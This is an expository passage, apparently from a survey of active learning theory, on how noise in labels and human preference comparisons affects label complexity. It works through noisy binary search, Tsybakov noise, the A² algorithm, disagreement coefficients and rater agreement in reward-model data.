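The bound also holds for every algorithm, however it turns labels into a rule, and even if its pool is unlimited. A developer has one training method and a finite pool, and may need more labels than the best possible learner would. Sugiyama and Uchida (2026), in *Pool-based Active Learning as Noisy Lossy Compression*, derive lower bounds for that situation, which include terms for how much the method overfits and how poorly its built-in assumptions suit the task.

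## Which kinds of noise leave most of the saving intact?

Unlike arbitrary noise, bounded noise keeps every flip rate below some fixed $\eta < 1/2$. The learner can then repeat its questions and still keep any exponential saving that a class allows without noise.

### Repeating the question

Suppose a rater picks the wrong version 16% of the time at every length, with independent errors. In the Bradley–Terry model, the two rewards in every pair would then differ by about 1.66. If the learner asks each of the ten questions in its binary search 11 times, the majority answer to a question is wrong about 0.4% of the time. The search uses 110 answers and succeeds 96% of the time.

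Many of those answers are unnecessary, because the first few often agree. A learner that moves on as soon as one version leads by four votes needs about six answers per question. Its search takes about 59 answers on average and succeeds almost 99% of the time. This stopping rule is a sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald studied in the 1940s.

In a pool, each example comes with a single label, so the learner gains no information by asking about the same example again. Hanneke and Yang get round this by dividing the examples into cells where the correct label is nearly always the same, and asking about different examples from one cell. For the length rater, a cell could contain pairs from many prompts that all have nearly the same average length. This works only if the errors are independent, and it doesn't correct a mistake the rater makes every time.

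### A binary search that tolerates errors

Waiting for near certainty at every step is still wasteful, because later answers also provide evidence about earlier questions. If the rater prefers the longer version at 0.6, that is further evidence that the ideal length is above 0.5. Castro and Nowak describe a search that uses this evidence, an idea that goes back to Horstein's 1963 work on sending messages over a noisy channel with feedback. Here the ideal length corresponds to the message, and the rater's answers correspond to the noisy channel.

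The learner starts by spreading a total weight of 1 evenly over all possible thresholds. It asks about the pair at the weighted median, which has half the weight on each side. It then multiplies the weight on the side the answer favours by 0.84 and the weight on the other side by 0.16, rescales the total to 1, and asks about the new median. This reweighting is Bayes' rule for a rater with a flip rate of 16%.

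Suppose the ideal length is again 0.637 and the rater makes a mistake on the third question. The first question is at 0.5, where the rater prefers the longer version, so 84% of the weight is then above 0.5. The second question is at the new median, 0.702, where the rater prefers the shorter version. The third is at 0.582, and the rater wrongly picks the shorter version. An ordinary binary search would discard everything above 0.582, including the ideal length. This learner instead leaves 16% of the weight there. The next three questions are at 0.510, 0.553 and 0.578, and the correct answers raise that share to 27%, 45% and 76%. The seventh question is at 0.642, close to the ideal length, so the learner has needed three extra questions to recover from the mistake.

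We can work out the speed of the search from the weights before rescaling. Each answer halves the total, because half of it shrinks to 0.84 of its size and the other half to 0.16. The weight at the true threshold shrinks to 0.84 of its size after a correct answer and to 0.16 after a wrong one. In base-2 logarithms, it loses

$$0.84\log_2\frac{1}{0.84}+0.16\log_2\frac{1}{0.16}\approx 0.63$$

on average, while the total loses 1. The true threshold therefore gains about 0.37 bits on the total with every answer. Narrowing the scale down to 1/1024 takes 10 bits, so the search takes about 27 questions, plus a few to confirm the result. *Noisy (Binary) Searching* (2021) bases its analysis on the same halving, and shows that it holds on average for the total weight without the heaviest candidate. No other strategy can do much better, since 0.37 bits is the most information that one answer from this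 rater can carry.

Castro and Nowak report that this search works extremely well in practice, but they knew of no proof of how fast its error falls. Burnashev and Zigangirov had proved a rate in 1974 for a modified version. It only considers thresholds on a grid, and it asks about one of the two grid points next to the median, choosing between them at random so that the average position is exactly the median. It also reweights as if the rater were less reliable than they are. If the grid has spacing $t$, the probability that the search ends in the wrong interval after $n$ questions is at most

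$$\frac1t\left(\frac12+\sqrt{\eta(1-\eta)}\right)^{n}.$$

For $\eta = 0.16$ and $t = 1/1024$, this falls below 5% after 70 questions. That is many more than 27, but halving the spacing adds only about five questions.

*Optimal query complexity for private sequential learning against eavesdropping* (2019), which uses the same algorithm, explains the cautious reweighting as a way to limit the damage from wrong answers. Caution also makes sense when the learner does not know the flip rate, because overestimating the rate does much less harm than underestimating it. If the learner assumes 30% and the true rate is 16%, each answer still provides 0.29 bits, and the search takes about 35 questions instead of 27. If it assumes 16% and the true rate is 32%, the true threshold loses weight on average, and asking more questions does not help.

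The method also fails if the errors depend on the example in an unfavourable way. For example, when a software fault swaps the answers between 0.48 and 0.53, the weights concentrate at 0.48 even if the ideal length is 0.7. Zhang and Chaudhuri (2014) note in *Beyond Disagreement-based Agnostic Active Learning* that researchers have extended binary search to several kinds of noise, but that it generally does not converge to the best rule under arbitrary noise.

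### The price of unreliable raters

As the flip rate $\eta$ approaches one half, the information in an answer falls to about $0.72(1-2\eta)^2$ bits. By this measure, a search that takes ten questions when every answer is correct takes 19 at a flip rate of 10%, 84 at 30%, 344 at 40%, about 1,400 at 45% and about 35,000 at 49%.

The same factor appears in problems with many features. Yan and Zhang (2017), in *Revisiting Perceptron*, studied linear classifiers that pass through the origin, which is also the form that a linear reward takes when the learner compares two answers. They assume that the examples are spread evenly over a sphere in $d$ dimensions. This rules out the worst-case distributions for linear classifiers, such as Dasgupta's circle, so an exponential saving is possible. Yan and Zhang proved that any active learner needs at least on the order of

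$$\frac{d\log(1/\varepsilon)}{(1-2\eta)^2}+\frac{\eta\log(1/\delta)}{(1-2\eta)^2}$$

labels to find a rule that disagrees with the true one on at most a share $\varepsilon$ of the examples.

The first term comes from a counting argument. There are roughly $(1/\varepsilon)^{d-1}$ linear classifiers that differ from each other by more than $\varepsilon$, so identifying the right one takes on the order of $d\log(1/\varepsilon)$ bits. An answer that is flipped with probability $\eta$ carries at most $(1-2\eta)^2$ bits, so the bound grows in proportion to $1/(1-2\eta)^2$. Compared with perfect labels, it is about twice as high at a flip rate of 16%, 25 times as high at 40%, 100 times at 45% and 2,500 times at 49%.

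Unreliable raters hurt a passive learner less than an active one. To reach an excess error of $\varepsilon$, a passive learner needs on the order of $d/((1-2\eta)\varepsilon)$ labels. At a flip rate of 45%, that is only ten times as many as with perfect labels. The advantage of active learning therefore narrows as the raters get worse, but at any fixed flip rate it still grows without limit as $\varepsilon$ shrinks.

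Yan and Zhang also gave an algorithm that matches their bound up to logarithmic factors. It keeps a current plane and requests labels for examples in a thin band on one side of it. If a label contradicts the plane, the algorithm reflects the plane so that the example ends up on the other side. The closer the example is to the plane, the less the reflection turns it, so the band leaves out the very closest examples. Each round of labels halves the angle between the current plane and the true one, so $\log_2(1/\varepsilon)$ rounds are enough.

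Yan and Zhang's algorithm also runs quickly, which had been hard to achieve with few labels. An algorithm from 2015 worked only for flip rates below about two in a million, and its successor handled every flip rate below one half but needed far more labels. Yan and Zhang's algorithm also tolerates arbitrary errors, and still needs only about $d\log(1/\varepsilon)$ labels, when the noise rate $\nu$ is below $\varepsilon$ by a small logarithmic factor.

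Hanneke and Yang found that bounded noise doesn't change which hypothesis classes are easy for active learning and which are hard. If a class has a finite star number, the number of labels needed grows as $1/(1-2\eta)^2$ times a power of $\log(1/\varepsilon)$. If the star number is infinite, as it is for intervals, an active learner needs about as many labels as a passive one on some distributions.

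### When raters hesitate near the threshold

Under Tsybakov noise, answers may get less reliable as pairs get closer to the threshold. Take again the rater who prefers the shorter version with probability $1/2+(x-\theta)$. If the learner mislabels a pair at distance $u$ from $\theta$, its rule is wrong with probability $1/2+u$ there instead of $1/2-u$, so its error rate on that pair goes up by $2u$. A rule with threshold $t$ mislabels all the pairs between $\theta$ and $t$, which gives it an excess error of

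$$\int_0^{|t-\theta|} 2u\,du=(t-\theta)^2.$$

To reach an excess error of $\varepsilon$, the learner therefore only has to find $\theta$ to within $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. For example, its estimate can be off by 0.1 for an excess error of 0.01, and by 0.01 for an excess error of 0.0001.

At a distance of $\sqrt\varepsilon$ from the threshold, the probability of a correct answer exceeds one half by $\sqrt\varepsilon$, so it takes on the order of $1/\varepsilon$ answers to find out which version the rater tends to prefer. The earlier steps of the binary search need fewer answers, because a question twice as far from the threshold needs only a quarter as many. Together, the earlier steps need about a third as many answers as the last one, so the whole search takes on the order of $1/\varepsilon$ labels.

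A passive learner needs a similar number of labels close to the threshold, but only a fraction of about $\sqrt\varepsilon$ of its labels fall there, so it needs on the order of $1/\varepsilon^{1.5}$ labels in total. For $\varepsilon = 0.0001$, ignoring constants, the passive learner needs a million labels and the active learner needs 10,000. With perfect answers, binary search would need about 13.

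Castro and Nowak, in *Upper and Lower Error Bounds for Active Learning*, use two hypothetical raters to show that no active learner can improve on $1/\varepsilon$. The first rater's ideal length is 0 and the second's is $t$. When the length $x$ is above $t$, both always prefer the shorter version, so those pairs don't distinguish them. Below $t$, the first rater picks the shorter version with probability $1/2+\mu x$ and the second with probability $1/2-\mu(t-x)$, where $\mu$ sets how quickly a rater's preference strengthens. These probabilities differ by $\mu t$ at every length below $t$, so each answer provides evidence of order $\mu^2t^2$ at most, whichever pair the learner asks about. With $t$ on the order of $\sqrt\varepsilon$, the learner needs on the order of $1/\varepsilon$ answers to tell the raters apart. If the pairs are random, only a share $t$ of them provide any evidence, and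 the number of answers needed rises to the order of $1/t^3$, or $1/\varepsilon^{1.5}$.

In 1,000 simulations of such a rater with random thresholds, the average excess error fell as $1/n$ with $n$ chosen examples and as $1/n^{2/3}$ with random ones, as the theory predicts. The error was lower with chosen examples for every number of labels tested.

The smooth Bradley–Terry rater, whose reward falls with the square of the distance from the ideal length, behaves the same way. With $2kh = 10$ as before, the probability of a correct answer exceeds one half by about $2.5|x-\theta|$ near the threshold, so the excess error is about $2.5(t-\theta)^2$. To reduce it to 0.001, the learner must find $\theta$ to within 0.02. At that distance, the rater is right 55% of the time, and about 270 answers settle a question with 95% confidence. Finding $\theta$ itself to within 0.001 would take more than 100,000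 answers, but almost all of them would be comparisons between versions that the rater likes about equally.

This holds even when length is not the only feature. Hanneke, Wang and Xu (2026), in *Optimal Learning under Tsybakov Noise*, point out that a logistic curve gives bounded noise only if the score inside it, here the difference in reward, is at least some fixed distance from zero for every example. A single near-tie in the pool can therefore violate the bounded-noise assumption. If differences in reward are no more concentrated around zero than elsewhere, the share of pairs within $\gamma$ of an even split is roughly proportional to $\gamma$, which is Tsybakov noise with $\alpha = 1/2$, or $\kappa = 2$.

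### Steeper and flatter curves

For other shapes of the crossing, the Castro and Nowak analysis from 2008 gives an excess error after $n$ labels on the order of

$$n^{-\kappa/(2\kappa-2)}\ \text{(active)}\qquad\text{and}\qquad n^{-\kappa/(2\kappa-1)}\ \text{(passive)},$$

up to a logarithmic factor in the active case. In terms of labels, an active learner needs on the order of $1/\varepsilon^{2-2/\kappa}$ and a passive one $1/\varepsilon^{2-1/\kappa}$. The passive learner needs more by a factor of $1/\varepsilon^{1/\kappa}$, because only a share $\varepsilon^{1/\kappa}$ of random examples fall close enough to the threshold to be useful.

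For $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and constants of one, a steep crossing with $\kappa = 1.5$ takes 100 active labels or 10,000 passive ones. With $\kappa = 2$, it takes 1,000 active labels or about 32,000 passive ones. A rater who hardly cares about length over a wide range around the ideal might have $\kappa = 4$, which requires about 32,000 active labels or 178,000 passive ones. As $\kappa$ grows, both numbers approach the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ and the advantage of active learning disappears.

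Castro and Nowak get close to these rates by running the Burnashev–Zigangirov search on a grid whose spacing depends on $\kappa$. A grid point may lie right at the threshold, where the answers are coin flips, so they split the labels between three grids, offset from one another by a third of the spacing. At most one grid can have a point too close to the threshold, so the learner accepts a result on which two agree. This wastes many of the labels, and they report that the basic search works very well without the extra grids.

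Their theory also assumes that the learner knows $\kappa$. Hanneke (2011), in *Rates of convergence in active learning*, proved that the general algorithm $A^2$ improves on the known passive rates under Tsybakov noise without knowing $\kappa$, and for many classes besides thresholds. His result requires a finite disagreement coefficient. To compute it, we take all rules that differ from the best one on at most a share $r$ of examples, find the share of examples on which these rules do not all agree, and divide that share by $r$. The coefficient is the largest value over all $r$. With evenly spread examples, it is 2 for thresholds and 5 when the best rule is an interval that covers a fifth of the scale.

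The ideal length may also vary with another feature, such as how technical the question is. If the learner assumes only that the ideal length is a smooth function of that feature, with two derivatives, the set of possible boundaries has infinite VC dimension. Castro and Nowak search for the threshold at several values of the feature and interpolate between the results. Their rates imply on the order of $1/\varepsilon^{1.25}$ active labels for $\kappa = 2$, compared with $1/\varepsilon^{1.75}$ passive ones. Even with bounded noise, the saving is no longer exponential, since the active learner needs on the order of $1/\varepsilon^{0.5}$ labels and the passive one $1/\varepsilon^{1.5}$.

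### Noise can make hard classes no harder

Thresholds are an easy class for active learning. For classes in general, Hanneke and Yang found two regimes of Tsybakov noise, which meet at $\alpha = 1/2$. In the high-noise regime, where $\alpha \le 1/2$, every class of VC dimension $d$ needs on the order of $d/\varepsilon^{2-2\alpha}$ labels, whether its star number is finite or infinite, up to logarithmic factors and a constant that depends on the noise. In the low-noise regime, where $\alpha > 1/2$, the exponent on $1/\varepsilon$ depends on the star number. For classes with a finite star number, it is still $2-2\alpha$, which falls towards zero as $\alpha$ approaches 1. For classes with an infinite star number, it stays at 1 in the worst case.

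Sorting the pairs into tiers by how far raters are from an even split shows why the regimes meet at $\alpha = 1/2$. At this value, the tier at a distance of about $\gamma$ contains a share of about $\gamma$ of all pairs, and each wrong label in it adds about $\gamma$ to the error rate on that pair. The tier's contribution therefore stays below $\varepsilon$ if the learner mislabels less than a fraction $\varepsilon/\gamma^2$ of the tier. Even for a class with an infinite star number, reaching that accuracy takes only about $d\gamma^2/\varepsilon$ correct labels, and the learner needs about $1/\gamma^2$ answers to establish each of them. Each tier therefore takes about $d/\varepsilon$ answers, whatever its $\gamma$.

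If near-ties are more common than this, the learner uses most of its labels to repeat questions in the tiers closest to an even split, and the number of labels this takes is about the same for every class of a given dimension. If near-ties are rarer, the clearer pairs take the most labels, and the number then depends on how hard it is to find informative examples, which the star number measures.

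Hanneke and Yang's algorithm uses the same trade-off. It stops working on an example once the votes have used too many labels, since a wrong guess on a near-tie does little harm. For the rater who prefers the shorter version with probability $1/2+(x-\theta)$, misclassifying every pair with a flip rate above 45% would add only half a percentage point to the error rate.

A passive learner needs on the order of $d/\varepsilon^{2-\alpha}$ labels under Tsybakov noise. In 2026, Hanneke and colleagues closed a logarithmic gap between the upper and lower bounds for this case that had remained for about twenty years. Active learning has a better exponent than passive learning for every $\alpha$ strictly between 0 and 1, even in classes where it saves almost no labels when the labels are perfect. For a class with an infinite star number, the advantage is largest at $\alpha = 1/2$. With $\varepsilon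 = 0.0001$, active learning reduces the number of labels by a factor of about 100 at $\alpha = 1/2$, and about 10 at $\alpha = 1/4$ and $\alpha = 3/4$.

Learning a linear reward takes on the order of $1/\varepsilon$ active labels in the worst case, even if the raters never err. Smooth Bradley–Terry noise at $\alpha = 1/2$ does not raise that exponent, but it raises a passive learner's exponent from 1 to 1.5. For $d = 100$ and $\varepsilon = 0.001$, the formulas give 100,000 active labels and about 3.2 million passive ones. These figures assume that the correct rule is in the learner's class. Otherwise, the bound for arbitrary noise applies.

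As $\varepsilon$ shrinks, the worst-case number of labels grows as follows, ignoring the dimension, constants and extra logarithmic factors.

| Noise model | Active, finite star number | Active, infinite star number | Passive | Exponential saving? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ | $1/\varepsilon$ | $1/\varepsilon$ | Yes, if the star number is finite |
| Bounded noise, flip rates up to $\eta$ | $\log(1/\varepsilon)/(1-2\eta)^2$ | $1/((1-2\eta)\varepsilon)$ | $1/((1-2\eta)\varepsilon)$ | Yes, if the star number is finite |
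| Tsybakov noise, $1/2<\alpha<1$ | $1/\varepsilon^{2-2\alpha}$ | $1/\varepsilon$ | $1/\varepsilon^{2-\alpha}$ | No |
| Tsybakov noise, $\alpha=1/2$ (smooth Bradley–Terry) | $1/\varepsilon$ | $1/\varepsilon$ | $1/\varepsilon^{1.5}$ | No |
| Tsybakov noise, $0<\alpha<1/2$ | $1/\varepsilon^{2-2\alpha}$ | $1/\varepsilon^{2-2\alpha}$ | $1/\varepsilon^{2-\alpha}$ | No |
| Arbitrary noise, noise rate $\nu$ | $\nu^2/\varepsilon^2$ | at least $\nu^2/\varepsilon^2$ | $\nu/\varepsilon^2$ | No |

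## How much can an active learner still save under arbitrary noise?

The lower bound for arbitrary noise would allow an active learner to save a factor of $1/\nu$ over a passive one, but it doesn't show that any algorithm does. The first algorithm for arbitrary noise appeared in 2006, but a saving of this order was not proved for every hypothesis class until 2025, and then only for small enough $\varepsilon$.

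### Why methods for perfect labels fail

The simplest general method for perfect labels is selective sampling, which Cohn, Atlas and Ladner proposed in 1994. The learner keeps every rule that agrees with all the labels so far. It picks a random example on which some of these rules disagree, requests the label, discards the rules that contradict it, and repeats. If every label is correct, the learner never discards the best rule.

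A single wrong label can make selective sampling fail. Suppose again that the rater's ideal length is 0.7 and a software fault swaps the answers between 0.48 and 0.53. The outcome depends on the first question between 0.48 and 0.7. There is a 23% chance that this question falls below 0.53, in which case the swapped answer permanently eliminates every higher threshold, including the right one. Otherwise, the answer is correct and rules out the faulty stretch.

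Balcan, Beygelzimer and Langford (2006), in *Agnostic Active Learning*, point out that when labels are noisy, a learner can also be misled by its own choice of questions. With perfect labels, it can reject any rule that gets even one example wrong, however it chose that example. With noise, it has to compare error rates, and a rule's error rate on the questions asked can differ from its error rate overall. Suppose the learner only asks about pairs between 0.45 and 0.55. The threshold 0.7 disagrees with half of those answers and the threshold 0.48 with only a fifth, although 0.7 is the better rule on the whole scale. The risk is greater because the most informative examples are often also the noisiest, as they are for a rater who hesitates near the ideal length.

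### The A² algorithm

Balcan and colleagues' algorithm, A² (for "agnostic active"), avoids both problems. It starts with the whole hypothesis class and works in rounds.

1. Draw random examples from the region where at least two of the surviving rules disagree, and request their labels.
2. For every surviving rule, compute a lower and an upper bound on its error rate in that region, wide enough that all the bounds hold at once with high probability.
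3. Discard every rule whose lower bound is higher than the smallest upper bound.
4. If the region of disagreement has shrunk by more than half, start a new round with fresh labels. If not, go back to the first step and add more labels to the current batch.

The algorithm stops when the remaining uncertainty about the best error rate, multiplied by the share of examples in the region, is at most $\varepsilon$. It then outputs the rule with the smallest upper bound.

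As long as the bounds hold, the best rule cannot be eliminated, because its lower bound never exceeds its true error rate and no other rule has a lower true error rate. Asking only about examples in the region of disagreement does not bias the comparison, because the surviving rules give the same answers outside the region and so make the same mistakes there. Inside it the examples are random, so a rule that looks better there is better overall.

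In the example with the software fault, suppose the first batch is large enough to measure every threshold's error rate to within 5 percentage points, and the measured rates happen to equal the true ones. The threshold 0.7 has an error rate of 5%, so its upper bound is 10%. The threshold 0.48 has an error rate of 17%, so its lower bound is 12%. That is above 10%, so A² discards it. The thresholds from 0.6 to 0.8 remain, and the faulty stretch is no longer in the region where they disagree.

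The second batch comes only from pairs between 0.6 and 0.8. These are a fifth of the scale, so an error of 5 percentage points within the region is an error of only 1 point overall. With the same precision as the first batch, the second narrows the surviving thresholds to between 0.68 and 0.72, and a third narrows them to between 0.696 and 0.704. The saving is exponential because each batch shrinks the region to a fifth of its width without having to be noticeably larger than the last.

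At that point the learner has located the ideal length to within 0.004, but it has estimated its own error rate only to within 5 percentage points. The swapped answers lie outside the region it has been sampling, and it did not need to count them precisely. A² can find a nearly optimal rule with fewer labels than it would take to measure how good that rule is, a property Balcan and colleagues call "almost contradictory".

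The region cannot always keep shrinking. In the earlier coin problem, A² quickly identifies the pairs at 0.5 as the only ones that matter, but it then has to collect over a thousand labels there, like any other learner. For thresholds, Balcan and colleagues proved an upper bound on the number of labels of order $\nu^2/\varepsilon^2$ when $\nu > \varepsilon$, up to logarithmic factors. This matches Kääriäinen's lower bound. Their exponential saving requires $\nu < \varepsilon/16$, so with a noise rate of 1% it applies only to excess errors above 16%.

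They also proved that A² never needs many more labels than a passive learner that relies on the same error bounds. Each time the region halves, the learner can tolerate twice the imprecision within it, which at least halves the number of labels needed for the next round. The total over all rounds is therefore at most twice the passive number, apart from a small adjustment for using the bounds repeatedly.

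### The disagreement coefficient

How quickly the region shrinks depends on the disagreement coefficient. In symbols, with $B(r)$ for the set of rules that differ from the best one on at most a share $r$ of the examples, it is

$$\theta_{\mathrm{dis}}=\sup_{r>\varepsilon}\;\frac{P\big(\text{two rules in } B(r) \text{ disagree on } x\big)}{r}.$$

The coefficient is 2 for thresholds because $B(r)$ contains the thresholds within $r$ of the best one, which disagree on a stretch of length $2r$. For intervals, the coefficient grows as the best interval gets narrower, from 5 for a fifth of the scale to 100 for 1% of it. If the rater rejects everything, the coefficient is $1/\varepsilon$. An interval of width $r$ is then within $r$ of the best rule wherever it lies on the scale, so for every example, some rules almost identical to the best one disagree about the label.

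The coefficient enters the label count as follows. Two rules can only disagree on an example if one of them is wrong about it. A rule whose error rate is close to $\nu$ therefore differs from the best rule on at most about $2\nu$ of the examples, and all such rules together disagree on at most about $2\theta_{\mathrm{dis}}\nu$. A passive learner would need on the order of $d\nu/\varepsilon^2$ random labels, and an active learner can skip those that fall outside the region of disagreement. What remains is on the order of

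$$\theta_{\mathrm{dis}}\cdot\frac{d\,\nu^2}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

A² has a worse factor, $\theta_{\mathrm{dis}}^2$, because it estimates the error rate of every surviving hypothesis over the whole region of disagreement, even though two of them may differ on only a small part of it. In his 2011 analysis of convergence rates, Hanneke credits a 2007 algorithm by Dasgupta, Hsu and Monteleoni with improving this dependence.

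In the earlier example with $d = 100$, $\nu = 0.1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, this bound is 20,000 labels if the coefficient is 2 and 50,000 if it is 5, compared with the active lower bound of 10,000 and the passive figure of 100,000. Once the coefficient reaches $1/\nu$, which is 10 here, the bound is no better than the passive figure.

Coefficients of that size are common. Even in a favourable case for active learning, linear classifiers through the origin with examples spread evenly over a sphere, the coefficient is about $2.5\sqrt{d}$. With $d = 100$ features this is 25, so the bound guarantees no saving at noise rates above 4%. The coefficient can be much larger for less even distributions. Sharma (2026), in *When Can Unlabeled Data Pools Replace Membership Queries?*, studied a family of distributions for linear classifiers with at least three features and perfect labels. The coefficient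 grows at most as $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ when the tails are light, as in the normal distribution, but can grow as $1/\varepsilon$ when they are heavy enough.

Sharma also proved that a different kind of learner needs only on the order of $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ labels on all of these distributions if it has an unlimited pool. A large coefficient can therefore mean that the method is unsuitable, and does not by itself make the problem hard.

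### The gap between the bounds

For a class with a large coefficient, the upper bound thus guaranteed no saving, while the lower bound still allowed one. No one knew whether a better algorithm or a better lower bound would close the gap.

Several algorithms improved on disagreement-based learning without settling this. Zhang and Chaudhuri's 2014 method uses a predictor that can abstain but is rarely wrong when it answers, and the learner requests labels only where it abstains. This helps with the rater who rejects everything. The surviving rules are narrow bands that could be anywhere on the scale, but each covers so little of it that predicting "reject" almost everywhere is safe whichever rule is right. Selective sampling and A² would still request labels along the whole scale.

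In 2021, Katz-Samuels, Zhang and colleagues noted in *Improved Algorithms for Agnostic Pool-based Active Classification* that the disagreement coefficient had only a worst-case justification. Some problems need as many labels as the coefficient indicates, but others with the same coefficient may need far fewer. Their method is never much worse than disagreement-based methods and is sometimes much better, but it can still be far from optimal.

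The pessimistic reading remained common. *Active Learning via Regression Beyond Realizability* (2025) summarised earlier work as showing that, without assumptions about the labels, active learning "cannot, in general, significantly outperform passive learning". *Towards Fundamental Limits for Active Multi-distribution Learning* (2025) studied the related problem of finding one rule that works for several populations, and pointed out that an existing active algorithm could need more labels than a passive one if the coefficient was large.

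### A saving for every class

In 2025, Hanneke determined the leading term of the optimal label complexity of active learning for every hypothesis class, and gave an algorithm that achieves it. This term contains no disagreement coefficient and is always smaller than the passive one by a factor proportional to the noise rate. The passive term is on the order of $d\nu/\varepsilon^2$, so the active one is on the order of $d\nu^2/\varepsilon^2$, which matches the old lower bound.

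The Tsybakov-noise algorithm that Hanneke and colleagues published in 2026 uses a similar strategy. The learner looks for two nearly optimal rules that disagree on many examples and sets those examples aside. It repeats this on the remaining examples until no such pair is left. A², by contrast, works with all the examples on which any two surviving rules disagree, which can be the entire pool even when each pair disagrees on very few examples.

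A rough calculation shows how this can remove the coefficient. Wherever two rules disagree, one of them is wrong, so setting aside a region where they disagree lowers the best achievable number of errors on the remaining examples by about half the region's size. Errors make up only a share $\nu$ to begin with, so the learner can set aside only about $2\nu$ of the examples in total. Within that part, it needs a precision of about $\varepsilon/(2\nu)$, which takes on the order of $d\nu^2/\varepsilon^2$ labels. On the remaining examples, any two surviving rules differ on a share of order $\varepsilon$ at most, and about $d/\varepsilon$ random labels are enough to choose between them.

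The total in this sketch is on the order of

$$\frac{d\,\nu^2}{\varepsilon^2}+\frac{d}{\varepsilon}.$$

For a fixed noise rate, the first part is the leading term: it grows faster than the second as $\varepsilon$ shrinks and eventually makes up almost the whole sum. But the second part is larger until $\varepsilon$ falls to $\nu^2$, where the two are equal. For a noise rate of 5%, that is an excess error of a quarter of a percentage point, and few applications need that much accuracy.

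With $d = 100$ and $\nu = 0.05$, active learning appears to need a twentieth as many labels as passive learning if we compare only the leading terms. The table adds the lower-order term $d/\varepsilon$ to both label counts, again with constants of one.

| Excess error $\varepsilon$ | Active, leading term | Active, total | Passive, total | Actual saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 100 | 2,100 | 4,000 | 1.9-fold |
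| 0.01 | 2,500 | 12,500 | 60,000 | 4.8-fold |
| 0.001 | 250,000 | 350,000 | 5,100,000 | 15-fold |

The lower-order term in Hanneke's bound need not be exactly $d/\varepsilon$, and its constants and logarithms also matter. But classes with an infinite star number need on the order of $1/\varepsilon$ labels even without noise, so some such term is unavoidable for them. The theorem therefore guarantees a saving for every class at high accuracy, but does not establish how large the saving is when an excess error of a few percentage points is acceptable.

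### Competing with the best learner for a given pool

In *A Competitive Algorithm for Agnostic Active Learning*, Eric Price and Yihan Zhou study that less demanding regime, requiring $\varepsilon$ to be at least some constant times $\nu$. A worst-case bound compares algorithms on the least favourable distribution of examples, but a learner can usually see its pool before it requests any labels. Price and Zhou instead compare their algorithm with the best one for the actual pool, and treat only the labels as a worst case.

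One case they give shows how much this can help. Suppose there are 1,024 numbered rules and two kinds of examples. On each of the first 1,024 examples, a different rule gives the label $+1$ and all the others give $-1$. On the other ten, each rule's labels spell out its number in binary. Asking for those ten labels identifies the right rule. The rules disagree on every example, so a disagreement-based learner picks from all of them at random, and only about one question in a hundred concerns one of those ten. Most of its other questions rule out only one rule.

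Price and Zhou's algorithm gives each rule a weight and reduces it by about 18% whenever an answer contradicts the rule, much like the noisy binary search, which always asks the most informative question. This is risky under arbitrary noise because the errors may fall on exactly that question, as they did when the fault covered the pair at 0.5. Price and Zhou's algorithm therefore picks each question at random from many informative ones. Spreading the questions more widely reduces the damage a given share of wrong labels can do, but the algorithm then learns less from an average answer.

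The best rule's share of the weight can also fall for a while. Another case in the paper has eight examples and three rules. The first rule has 90% of the weight and is right on only the last four examples. The second has almost all the rest and is wrong on all eight. The third has a weight of one in a million and is wrong only on the last example. The learner starts with the last four examples, where the two heavy rules disagree. The third rule's share falls there because it is wrong once and the first rule is never wrong. But the second rule loses weight much faster, and once it has little left, the learner moves to the first four examples and finds that the third rule is best. To make sure the learner reaches those examples, the algorithm halves the influence of any dominant group of similar rules when it chooses questions.

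For a million rules, the factor of $\log|H|$ that separates this algorithm from the best possible one is about 14, up to constants. Much of this gap comes from requiring the algorithm to run in a reasonable time. Even with perfect labels, choosing the fewest questions resembles the set cover problem, because each question eliminates a set of wrong rules and the learner wants a few questions that together eliminate them all. Price and Zhou derived their hardness result from the known difficulty of approximating set cover.

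### Which of these methods can run

A² needs error bounds for every surviving rule. This is easy for thresholds, because the learner can store the survivors as a range or a short list. A linear classifier with 100 features has far too many possible rules to go through, and a neural network has even more. Price and Zhou's algorithm has the same limitation, because its running time is polynomial in the number of rules and examples, and there are $10^{100}$ rules if each of 100 weights can take ten values. Their guarantee also assumes that the learner knows the distribution of examples and can ask about any of them. They leave the case of a finite pool open.

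Hanneke's 2025 theorem concerns the number of labels and doesn't guarantee a short running time. The related algorithm for Tsybakov noise must repeatedly search the hypothesis class for pairs of good rules that disagree widely. No one knows how to do that quickly for rich classes in general.

The more practical methods use an ordinary training procedure to search for good rules. *Activized Learning* (2011) says the 2007 algorithm of Dasgupta, Hsu and Monteleoni set a new standard of simplicity. To decide whether to request a label, the algorithm trains one rule assuming the label is $+1$ and another assuming it is $-1$. If one rule fits the earlier data much worse than the other, the learner can infer the label without requesting it.

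*Agnostic Active Learning Without Constraints* (2010) drops the set of surviving rules entirely. Its learner requests each label with some probability, which is higher when the two possible answers fit the earlier data about equally well. A label it had a one-in-ten chance of requesting counts ten times. On average, these weights cancel the bias from choosing which labels to request, so the learner can estimate the error rate of any rule, including rules from a different class. A developer can therefore reuse the labels to train another model later.

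Both methods assume that the training procedure finds the rule with the fewest errors. Finding that rule from noisy labels is NP-hard for linear classifiers, so in practice developers minimise a smoother measure of error, such as the logistic loss used to fit a Bradley–Terry reward model. Most guarantees for active learning with such losses require the true answer probabilities to be in the learner's class, which rules out misspecification. *Active Learning via Regression Beyond Realizability* relaxes this requirement. Roughly, the best function in the class may get the probabilities wrong, but it must clearly favour one label wherever the true probabilities do. The algorithm outputs several classifiers, each used on the examples where it is confident, so a developer who wanted a single reward model would still have to train one from them.

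## What do errors in human comparisons look like?

When two people compare the same two answers from a language model, they typically prefer the same one 70% to 75% of the time. Agreement would be about that high if each rater independently had a one-in-six chance of picking the wrong answer on every pair, or if raters were always right on half of the pairs and guessed on the others. Repeating questions helps the learner in the first case, but in the second it wastes labels on pairs with no clear winner. If raters disagree because they want different things, a learner that fits one reward to all of them may not have the right rule in its hypothesis class. The choice of noise model therefore depends on why raters disagree.

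### How often raters agree with each other

Stiennon and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained a model to summarise Reddit posts. They hired raters through a freelancing site and two labelling companies, trained them, and kept those who worked fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough. The raters agreed with each other on 72% of the training pairs. On the pairs for which the researchers had supplied the most labels, raters agreed with researchers 77% of the time (±2 points), and researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time (±4 points). The researchers wrote the instructions but were no more consistent than the raters, so carelessness is unlikely to be the main cause of the disagreement.

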